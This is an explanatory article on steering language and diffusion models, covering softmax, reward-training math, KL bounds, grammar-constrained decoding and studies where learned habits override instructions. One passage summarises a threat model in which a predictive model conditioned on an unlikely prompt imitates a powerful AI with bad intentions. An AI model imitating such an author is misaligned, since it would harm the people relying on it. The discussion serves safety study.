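# Steering a generative model away from its training data: what goes wrong and how to predict it

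## Generative models and the ways to steer them

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from a large collection of examples which texts or images are likely, and that produces new ones accordingly. Chatbots run on generative models of text, and most image generators run on generative models of pictures. People usually want something more specific than a typical output, so they steer the model, which means shifting a trained model's outputs without retraining it. The most familiar way to do this is with a prompt. Steering tends to work well when the request is close to what the model would have produced anyway, but it can go wrong in several ways when the model assigns a low probability to what is requested.

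*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model "What is machine learning?" while steering it to use emojis. If the steering is too weak, the model explains that machine learning is a subset of artificial intelligence but uses no emojis. This is under-steering, where the output stays close to the default, the output the model tends to give when steering is absent or too weak. With a suitable amount of steering, the model gives the same explanation with a few emojis. This is a success because the answer addresses the question coherently and has the requested trait. If the steering is too strong, the model produces a row of emojis and no explanation. This is over-steering, where the output no longer addresses the prompt coherently.

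Overgeneralization is harder to spot. An answer with the requested emojis might also have a breezy tone, exclamation marks and a more childish explanation than the reader needed, none of which was requested. It would still pass the test that Fan and colleagues apply, because it makes sense and contains emojis. Overgeneralization also covers instructions that spread to the wrong cases. A company might tell its assistant to use emojis in casual chat, and then find them in a reply to a customer who has just reported a death in the family. In *AI Steerability 360*, a software toolkit for comparing steering methods, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) treat such side effects on untargeted behaviours as a standard thing to measure.

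### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often tens of thousands of entries long. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be positive or negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

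pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, work through this calculation for a vocabulary of four words. After the opening "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The exponentials are roughly 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to about 7.5, so the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logit for "all" is 1.7 higher than the logit for "that", which makes "all" exp(1.7), or about 5.5, times as probable. Steering has to close that gap to make "that" the most probable word, and the gaps in a real model can be much wider.

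The software then needs a rule for picking a token. Always taking the most probable one produces text that is generic and often repetitive, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. Picking at random according to the probabilities produces weird sentences fairly often, because the odd tokens at the bottom of the list are individually rare but very numerous. A common compromise is to divide all the logits by a number, the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10 the four words are nearly equally probable. Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, so if the model ranks an emoji far below a full stop, no temperature will make the emoji the more probable of the two.

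Once the software has picked a token, it appends the token to the text and the network computes a fresh set of probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where the vertical bar means "given". In the textbook example "all" has a probability of 0.44, and "the" has a probability of 0.77 once "all" is in place, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Heintz (2026), in lecture slides from Linköping University, treats predicting the next token and assigning a probability to a whole text as two equivalent views of a language model. The second view explains why such a model favours "I saw a van" over the similar-sounding "eyes awe of an".

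Because the token probabilities multiply, small disadvantages compound. If a requested style makes each token half as probable as the model's default token, after twenty tokens the requested text is about a million times less probable than the default text. A good prompt can shrink that disadvantage, because each token's probability also depends on the prompt. The difficult cases are improbable requests, where the correct output stays improbable even with the request in the context.

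### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine which logits it computes. In the first stage, pretraining, the network assigns probabilities to the next token at every position in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is 0.82 when p is 0.44 and 2.5 when p is 0.08. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. If writers continue some phrase with "all" 44% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, so the model's probabilities move towards the frequencies in its training text.

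A model at this stage continues documents and does not yet work well as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, answers George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which also had later training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

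That later training comes in several kinds. Instruction tuning applies the same next-token loss to a smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses. In preference training, people compare two whole responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the preferred one more probable and responses like the rejected one less probable. Lambert adds a newer kind, in which the reward depends on checking whether the answer is correct, which is possible for much of mathematics and programming.

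Training on rewards usually includes a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and the penalty has a consequence for steering. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as a shift of the earlier model towards high-reward responses, with a coefficient β that sets the price of moving. In the ideal case the new probability of a response y to a prompt x is

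p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where r is the reward and ∝ means "proportional to". The old probability is still there as a factor. A response that starts out a million times less probable than its rival needs a reward lead of about 13.8β to draw level, and a response with an old probability of zero never appears at all. Actual training only approximates this formula, but it gives a fair idea of why habits from pretraining can outlast a good deal of later work.

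The learned distribution is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to possible outputs after all these stages. It approximates the distribution of the training data, as changed by the later training. A chatbot's default output is therefore often quite unlike the average web page. For example, a courteous, well-organised answer may be uncommon on the internet but still be by far the assistant's most probable output. A request for a rude, rambling answer then goes against the learned distribution, even though the web contains many examples of such writing.

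### How a diffusion model turns noise into an image

Most image generators are diffusion models, which work on the whole picture at once. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels is a list of 786,432 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Nearly all the points in this space look like television static. The ones that look like photographs or paintings occupy a very small part of it, and the model has to reach that part.

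Training adds random noise to real pictures in small steps until only static remains. The network learns to reverse this by estimating the noise in a noisy picture. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that this amounts to learning the score, the gradient of the log probability density, ∇ₓ log p(x). If log probability is the height of a landscape, the score at any point is an arrow that points straight uphill and is longer where the slope is steeper. The model learns a separate set of arrows for each noise level.

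The score is more practical to compute than the probability itself because it doesn't require a sum over all possible pictures. Softmax can divide by a sum over a vocabulary of tokens, but nobody can compute the corresponding sum for pictures. That sum is the same for every picture, so dividing by it shifts every log-probability by the same amount and doesn't change the slope, which is the score.

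The score can also be used to remove noise. If a picture has added noise of standard deviation σ, adding σ² times the score gives exactly the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind it, weighted by how plausible each is. This average can be a poor picture. For example, if the data has only two possible values, −1 and 1, and they are equally common, a noisy reading of 0 could have come from either. The average is then 0, which is not a possible value. For the same reason, the average is blurry when the noise is heavy, so the software has to approach the final picture gradually.

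Generation therefore starts from pure noise and repeats a small update many times. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) breaks the update into three parts: a linear term in the current picture, the score, and fresh noise. According to Lai and colleagues, the standard early version of the method typically needs 1,000 steps. Later methods need fewer. The early steps determine the overall layout, and the later ones fill in detail.

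Developers make the picture depend on a prompt by giving the network the text as a further input. The network then estimates a conditional score, which points towards pictures that are probable given that text. The outcomes from the emoji example can also occur here. Someone who asks for a zebra with red and white stripes may get an ordinary zebra (under-steering), a garish smear with no recognisable animal (over-steering), or the right zebra standing in red grass (overgeneralization).

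### Four means of steering

Miehling and colleagues sort control methods by whether they act on the input, the weights, the internal state, or the process that produces the output. Changing the weights usually requires more training, and the change lasts until someone undoes it. Prompts, system instructions, guidance and activation steering leave the weights unchanged and act only while the model runs.

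A prompt changes the model's input. It is the text that a user gives the model, and it may contain a question, an instruction, or a few worked examples of the task. Everything the model generates is conditional on the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin stress that the weights stay fixed while the prompt changes the context and therefore the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally to produce its output.

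A system instruction, or system prompt, also changes the input. The developer writes it, and the software places it before whatever the user types, usually out of the user's sight. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a user asks for the capital of France, but the text the model receives begins with a description of it as a helpful and knowledgeable assistant and an instruction to answer concisely and correctly. Real system prompts can be far longer. The one for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long and covers topics from the length of bullet points to weapons. Unlike a user's prompt, a system instruction applies to every conversation, including ones its author never thought of, so overgeneralization is a particular worry.

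Guidance changes the sampling rule of a diffusion model. In its most common form, the sampler estimates the score at each step with and without the prompt, then amplifies the difference by a factor γ, the guidance scale. Setting γ = 1 gives plain conditional sampling. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires et al., 2026) classes guidance of this form among the methods that add scores together as a heuristic, since the sum is generally not the exact score of the desired distribution.

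Activation steering changes a language model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token. While the model generates, the method adds a vector, multiplied by a steering strength α, to the activations at a chosen layer. A common choice of vector is the average activation on texts that have the desired trait minus the average on texts that lack it. For the emoji request, these texts are answers with and without emojis, and the user's question stays the same. A prompt affects activations only through the network's ordinary processing, so the resulting activations are always ones that some text produces. Adding a vector can lead to activations that no text produces, and with a large α they may be unlike any that the model computed in training.

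Unlike γ and α, which an operator can raise by a tenth or double, a prompt has no numerical strength setting. Someone who finds the emojis missing can reword the request, repeat it or add examples, but has no direct measure of how much more strongly the new prompt steers the model.

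## What makes a requested output improbable

The chance that a random web page contains a limerick about a tax audit might be less than one in a billion. An assistant asked for one will still produce it almost every time, because requests for limericks are usually followed by limericks. It is easy to steer a model toward outputs like this, which are rare in general but likely once requested.

Other outputs stay unlikely even after the model has read the request. Suppose someone asks for 200 words that never use the letter e. The request makes words without an e far more likely than usual, perhaps 97% likely at each position. If that figure holds for every word, the probability that all 200 comply is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

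The training data also gives no basis for some outputs, such as next week's lottery numbers. Softmax gives every number a positive probability, so the model can always produce an answer, but those probabilities are unrelated to the actual draw. A low probability is a poor test of whether the training data gives a basis for an output, because a model could put 90% of its probability on one invented answer.

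E is the set of outputs that satisfy a request x. For the limerick, P(E) is tiny but P(E | x) is close to 1. For the e-less text, P(E | x) is still small. For the lottery numbers, P(E | x) has some value, but no data determines what it should be.

### Impossible sentences and merely unlikely ones

Unlikely outputs are hard to distinguish in practice from outputs with no basis, because a network can assign sensible probabilities to sentences that were not in its training data. *Shades of Zero* (2025) tests this with 70 phrases that each have several endings. "Baking a cake inside" can continue with an oven (probable), an airfryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) or a sigh (inconceivable). Five models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, gave clearly different probabilities to the four kinds of ending. A baseline that only counts word sequences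 in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate them. So the networks' probabilities reflect more than how often a phrase has occurred, and a phrase that is missing from the data can still have a basis.

The picture gets worse when other cues point the wrong way. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where one sentence describes a possible event and the other an impossible one. They counted a model as right when it gave the possible sentence the higher probability. All 35 models in their main experiments were base models, with no instruction training. The authors also tested the Pythia family to study the effect of size. The largest, Pythia 12B, got these results on 154 English pairs per comparison, illustrated with endings for "The cure for the disease was discovered by the":

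| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Pairs the model got right |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical) | stamp (unrelated) | 100.0% |
| doctor (typical) | medication (related) | 92.3% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 76.8% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 29.0% |

The score in the last row is below chance, and every model in the main experiments scored at or below chance on this comparison, both in English and in a smaller set of 57 Mandarin pairs. Model size didn't help; the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, scored 29.7%. Medications are much more closely related to cures than guests are, and that relatedness evidently outweighs the fact that medications do not discover things. The sentences cover only one kind of impossibility, in which an inanimate thing does something only a living being can do, so the exact rates may not apply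 to other kinds.

The networks may still represent the difference between improbable and impossible sentences in their activations, even where their output probabilities don't reflect it. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) computed a vector from the activations for two kinds of sentence, such as improbable and impossible ones, in the same way as for activation steering. They then checked which sentence of a new pair lay further along it. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probability at every distinction they tested. It also did so on adversarial pairs, some of which came from the same collection as the English sentences above. In smaller models the results were much less clear.

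These results show that an output's probability combines how possible the event is with how typical it is, how common its words are and how well they fit the topic. A network may hold information about possibility that has little effect on which word comes next. A requested output can therefore be improbable for reasons unrelated to whether it is sensible or correct.

### The least that a constraint can cost

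However an output came to be improbable, there is a lower limit on how far steering has to move the model to get it. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P is the model's original distribution and Q is the distribution after steering, then

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y) / P(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. This is the average, over outputs drawn from Q, of the logarithm of how many times more probable Q makes them than P does. It is zero when Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

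Now suppose that steering forces the output into the set E, which has probability p under P. One way to do this is to keep the outputs in E, discard the rest and rescale. That gives the true conditional distribution, P_E(y) = P(y) / p for every y in E. Any other distribution Q that stays inside E satisfies

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y) / (p × P_E(y))) = KL(Q‖P_E) + ln(1/p).

The first term on the right cannot be negative, so the total is at least ln(1/p). It equals ln(1/p) only when Q is the true conditional distribution. For an event with a probability of one in a million, about the chance of twenty heads in a row from a fair coin, the minimum is 13.8 nats. The reward lead of 13.8β in Zhao's formula for training on rewards comes from the same logarithm.

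Steering a model to produce a one-in-a-million event 90% of the time, instead of every time, only slightly reduces how far it must move from its original distribution. The minimum KL divergence falls from about 13.8 nats to about 12.1.

The value of p depends on the text already in the model's context. If the tax limerick has a probability of one in a billion on a random page, forcing it without a prompt requires changing the model's output distribution by at least 20.7 nats. Once the request is in the context and p has risen to 0.8, that minimum falls to 0.22 nats. For the text without the letter e, it is still about 6.1 nats after the request.

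Output can be good even when the divergence is large. The true conditional distribution keeps all the valid outputs in their original proportions, so if those outputs are good, the result can be coherent. But the most probable outputs in E may not be the ones the user had in mind, and the steering method may not sample from the true conditional distribution.

### The likeliest explanation of an unlikely prompt

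Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, work out what the first problem would look like in a pure predictor, a model that does nothing except predict what its source of data would contain. For such a model a prompt is an observation. Its continuation depends on what kind of world, and what kind of author, would have produced that text. In symbols, the probability of a source s given the prompt is

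P(s | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | s) × P(s),

and the continuation is an average over sources with these weights.

Suppose a prompt opens like a newspaper report of a cheap pill that cures baldness. If one document in ten billion is a genuine report of this kind, and one in ten million is an advertisement or a joke with the same opening, the genuine report is a thousand times less probable. The predictor will almost always continue with an advertisement or a joke. Extra detail can help. If half of genuine reports name a medical journal and only 1% of the advertisements and jokes do, adding the journal's name cuts the odds against a genuine report from 1,000 to 1 down to 20 to 1. Hubinger and colleagues similarly recommend adding observations to the prompt, such as a date, a web address or independent coverage, until the wrong explanations become less likely than the right one.

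They also consider explanations other than fiction. A video with small violations of physics might be an animated film. A sufficiently odd text might be a prompt that somebody wrote for a language model, in which case the natural continuation is more of the prompt. The most likely source also changes over time. An exceptionally strong game of chess probably came from a grandmaster in 1990 and almost certainly from a computer in 2022. Their most serious worry is that a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe would be so surprising that its most likely author might be a powerful AI with bad intentions, which the predictor would then imitate.

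They also give an example from GPT-3.5. Under the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, attributing the document to a research organisation, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The new heading changed what kind of document was likely to follow, but a document that claims to solve a problem may not solve it.

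Some of the argument's premises hold up better than others for an assistant with instruction training.

The weakest assumption is that the prompt is a found document whose existence needs explaining. After instruction tuning, the obvious explanation for a request for a newspaper story about a baldness pill is that a user wants one. Hubinger and colleagues list "the model treats the text as a prompt" among the ways a predictor can fail, but an assistant is meant to treat the text that way.

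After reward training, the premise that outputs follow the probabilities of pretraining is still partly true. In Zhao's formula, training on rewards multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Conditioning is the extreme case, in which the factor is 1 for outputs that satisfy the constraint and 0 for all others. Hubinger and colleagues also count reward training as a form of conditioning when it includes a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. They find it plausible that many tuned models are still well described as predictors, but are unsure that this is the best description of models trained on human preferences.

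The tendency to fill in details that the prompt leaves open, such as who is speaking and how expert they are, probably survives instruction training best. The GPT-3.5 model in the alignment example had already been through that training, and a few words about the supposed source still changed its answer completely. But this inference was inconsistent. Asked whether newspaper articles were authentic, a related model often rejected those dated after 2022, but it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. These are small tests on models from 2022, so they are weak evidence about current assistants.

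### Why choosing token by token differs from conditioning

A model that sampled from the true conditional distribution would at least satisfy a constraint with the smallest possible change to its original distribution. Most software doesn't do this, because it chooses one token at a time without accounting for how the text will end.

Suppose the output must be valid, and its first token is either A or B. The model gives A a probability of 0.9, but only 1% of its continuations after A are valid. It gives B a probability of 0.1, and 90% of its continuations after B are valid. The probability of a valid output that starts with A is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. True conditioning on validity therefore picks A about 9% of the time (0.009 / 0.099).

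The common shortcut is masking. At each step the software removes every token that would make a valid output impossible, rescales the remaining probabilities and picks a token. Both A and B can still lead to a valid output, so masking removes neither and picks A 90% of the time. After A, it has to force an ending that the model would have chosen only 1% of the time. If the ending is a single token, true conditioning diverges from the original model by ln(1/0.099), or 2.3 nats, and masking diverges by about 4.2. The extra 1.8 nats are the term KL(Q‖P_E) from the derivation above.

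This matters in practice because a great deal of software needs output in an exact format, such as JSON (a standard format for data), a database query or program code. Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees the format by masking tokens according to a formal grammar. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed that it also distorts the model's distribution. The correct rule is

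P(next token | text so far, valid) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × c,

where c is the probability that the model, left to continue freely after that token, would end up with a valid output. Masking replaces c with 1 whenever a valid ending exists at all, however improbable it is.

In one demonstration, researchers asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string that ends in 1. Without constraints, it complied about 90% of the time. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that accepts any five-digit binary string starting with 1, but only 00000 among those starting with 0. Under this constraint, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model started with 0 about as often as with 1, and after a 0 the grammar allowed only 00000, which violates the instruction.

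*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that is easy to check by hand. If the model picks every digit at random, each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17. Masking instead gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking is harmless if and only if c is the same for every token the mask allows. They measured the error in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event, on a scale from 0 to 1. For small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance between masking and true conditioning in Qwen3-8B ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. The error was largest for the most improbable request, strings of balanced brackets, where the distance reached 0.996 and the two distributions barely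 overlapped. Without the constraint, the model produced a valid bracket string only about once in ten million attempts, so any distribution that satisfies the constraint must have a KL divergence of at least about 16 nats from the model's own.

Computing c exactly is intractable for grammars in general, so researchers have tried to estimate it. Park and colleagues start with ordinary masking and record how much probability the mask removed along each path. After one sample of 00000, the estimated value of opening with 0 drops to almost nothing. With enough samples the method converges on the true conditional distribution, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that it can take thousands of samples even to begin converging. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) returns to the simplest exact method, letting the model write freely and discarding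 invalid outputs, and saves time by recording which openings have already failed. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to predict c from information the masking software already has. On average this reduced the divergence from the true conditional distribution to a quarter or a fifth of masking's, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long.

A more faithful sample is not always a better answer, though. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 programs per problem from Mistral-7B with each method. On one problem, their method found a correct program 1,588 times and masking only 12 times. On another, masking found one 363 times and their method only 69, because their method converged slowly and masking happened to favour the most likely outcome. They suggest that faithful sampling helps when the model has already learned to solve the task. If the model's distribution favours wrong answers,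 sampling from it accurately will not help, and it may be better to change the distribution. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this by keeping the mask on during reinforcement learning and rewarding complete outputs, so that training can account for what the mask ignores.

Any method that adjusts each token's probability without accounting for what can follow can cause the same problem as grammars. For example, simply raising the logit of every emoji could put one in the middle of a sentence that then has no natural continuation. Guidance in diffusion models also fails to sample from the intended distribution.

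### Reaching unlikely tokens with a prompt

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, found strong evidence that prompts can elicit even very improbable outputs, at least when the output is a single token. They took short passages from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and had a computer search for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, when placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most probable next token. They used Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, which are small and old by current standards.

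The search made the passage's real next word the model's top choice more than 97% of the time. It succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was among the 75 tokens the model originally ranked highest. Other targets were drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, so most were initially very unlikely. Surprisingly, some of the least likely tokens of all became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets the search could reach, a token's original rank barely predicted how long the prompt had to be.

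An output that is unlikely under one wording of a request may be likely under another, so a single failed prompt is weak evidence that a model cannot produce it. The minimum departure from P that a constraint requires still applies, but rewording the prompt changes P and therefore p.

The result has limits. With Falcon-7B, the search found prompts for only 46% of the targets drawn from the whole vocabulary, though this is a lower bound because a better search might have found more. The optimiser could also use meaningless strings as prompts, which a person would rarely find by chance. And making one token the most likely is much easier than controlling a whole text. The e-less paragraph needs 200 successes in a row, and a prompt that works for the first word may have no effect on the fiftieth.

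Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some targets are unreachable for self-attention, the operation through which the tokens in a text affect one another's activations. The fixed passage pushes the output of this operation in some direction, and the prompt must cancel any part of that push that points away from the target. No prompt can do this if that part exceeds a limit proportional to the number of tokens in the prompt. Longer prompts can therefore reach more targets, but the theorem covers only a single attention layer and doesn't establish the limit for a complete model.

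## When the learned habit overrides the instruction

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, then gave it a problem with a new order of operations, in which addition and subtraction go before multiplication and division. The model had to find (3x − 2) / (x − 2) at x = 0. Under the new rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2), or −6, and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 3. The model followed the usual order, multiplying first, and answered 1.

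A learned habit overrides an instruction when the instruction is clear and the model can do the task, but the output still follows a more familiar pattern. This is a form of under-steering, because the output stays close to the default. Image generators have similar trouble combining things that rarely appear together.

The model can also give the same wrong answer because it lacks the skill to calculate in an unusual order or because it misread the rule. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is what a system is able to do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A failure under one wording is a failure of performance, and only a further test can show whether the model also lacks the competence.

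A wrong answer can be a clue that the model followed its learned habit. In the example, the ordinary rule gives 1, which is the model's answer. Chen and colleagues describe two more cases. When a problem redefined the number of divisors of 12 so that the answer was 5, the model gave the usual 6. When a problem defined speed as time divided by distance, the model still divided distance by time.

These cases come from a larger test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote standard maths problems around false rules. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 74.8% of a standard set and 41.2% of the rewritten problems, and a 3-billion-parameter model solved 64.2% and 36.0%. Three reviewers checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 95% solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the drop. But the scores don't separate answers that follow the old rule from ordinary slips in applying the new one,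 so the drop probably overstates the effect of habit.

### Likely and unlikely answers

Earlier evidence came from tasks with one right answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. The likely sentences came from a news site. To make the unlikely ones, the researchers replaced some words with improbable words of the same length, then shuffled the word order. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

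Shifting letters is equally easy whatever the letters spell, so the probability of the sentence should make no difference. Bayes' rule shows why:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer).

P(answer) is how common the answer is in general. P(input | answer) is how probable the input would be if that answer were right. In a deterministic task, only one answer fits the input, so P(input | answer) is zero for all the others. Multiplying zero by any P(answer) still gives zero, so how common an answer is doesn't affect which one is right.

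A trained network only approximates these probabilities, however, and it gives wrong answers small positive values instead of zero. Suppose a model has to count a list of 29 letters. It puts P(input | answer) for 30 at a tenth of the value for 29, and 30 is twenty times as common in text. The odds are then 20 × 0.1, or 2 to 1, in favour of the wrong answer. If the list has 30 letters and the model puts the value for 29 at a tenth of the value for 30, the odds are 20 × 10, or 200 to 1, in favour of the right answer. Ku and colleagues report a gap about as wide, with GPT-4 counting correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's behaviour should show this pattern, not that the network carries out the calculation.

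GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong with 7/5 and 31. A cipher with a shift of 12 is over 100 times rarer online than one with a shift of 13. When GPT-4 tried to decode a shift-12 message about something not being planned from the beginning, it produced a fluent sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

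These results only partly fit the definition of a habit overriding an instruction, because the habit was filling gaps in GPT-4's skill with the cipher more than overriding that skill. GPT-4 failed on about half of even the likely sentences, and guessing a common word is a good strategy when a few letters are uncertain.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to spend more reasoning tokens on unlikely answers. Token counts sometimes showed that a task was harder for the model even when accuracy did not. For example, the model formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the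 second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, the rarer task.

Both models are long out of date, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models. But the o1 result suggests that training for reasoning can greatly improve a skill without removing the model's bias toward likely text. We would expect this from the formula for reward training, in which a response's probability before training remains as a factor.

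### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

Altered puzzles give a cleaner test because researchers can make a problem easier and check whether the model does worse. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this with 97 well-known puzzles. In one of them, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some thought. The researchers changed the 13 to 15, so that each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

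Every model did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. Leftovers from the original puzzle appeared in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. Twenty-two of o1's solutions were nearly the same as the solution to the original puzzle and gave a wrong answer. Leftovers didn't always lead to a wrong answer. For the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it reworked the old proof instead of simply pairing off the chameleons.

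To find out whether the models lacked the skill, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting and the same logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. All nine models in this test did better on the rewritten versions, by 5 to 19 percentage points, so resemblance to the famous puzzles caused some of the errors. But GPT-4o still solved only 52% of the rewritten puzzles, up from 33%. Some of the remaining errors may come from recalling a puzzle's structure instead of its wording, but some are probably due to lack of skill.

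In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out misreading as the cause. Their test set, ReasoningTrap, has 84 maths problems with an added condition that changes the answer, and 80 puzzles altered to be trivial. One puzzle adapts the rabbit-breeding problem by making the first pair permanently infertile. A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile, and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence.

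For each attempt, a second model judged whether the early part of the reasoning reflected the problem's actual conditions. Jang and colleagues then calculated accuracy on only the attempts that passed. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-32B recognised the conditions of the puzzles in 96% of attempts but solved only 38% of those. With thinking off, it recognised them in 84% of attempts and solved 74% of those. In thinking mode, the model usually wrote the condition down and then departed from it, so misreading can't be the main reason it did badly.

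In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The models were close to perfect on the originals. On the variants, the six proprietary models scored between 29.5% (GPT-4o) and 59.7% (o3), and the five small open models between 22.1% and 49.7%. Some of these errors may not come from habit, because some variants are strange. In one, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting any fur wet, and the intended explanation is apparently that the dog is bald. A model could miss that without remembering any other puzzle.

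### The riddle experiment

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, tested people as well as models. The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, simply because that is the next day. Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest word for word, to see how many it had memorised.

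| | Original riddles right | Altered riddles right | Originals recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
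| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| 100 adults | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost 29 points ahead of the next model on the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the originals and the worst on the altered ones. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. The human participants handled the altered riddles well but often missed the trick in the originals.

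### Requests for a set frequency

Some instructions specify how often something should happen. For example, a company might want its assistant to mention a discount in one conversation out of ten. No single reply can violate such an instruction, so a failure shows up only over many conversations.

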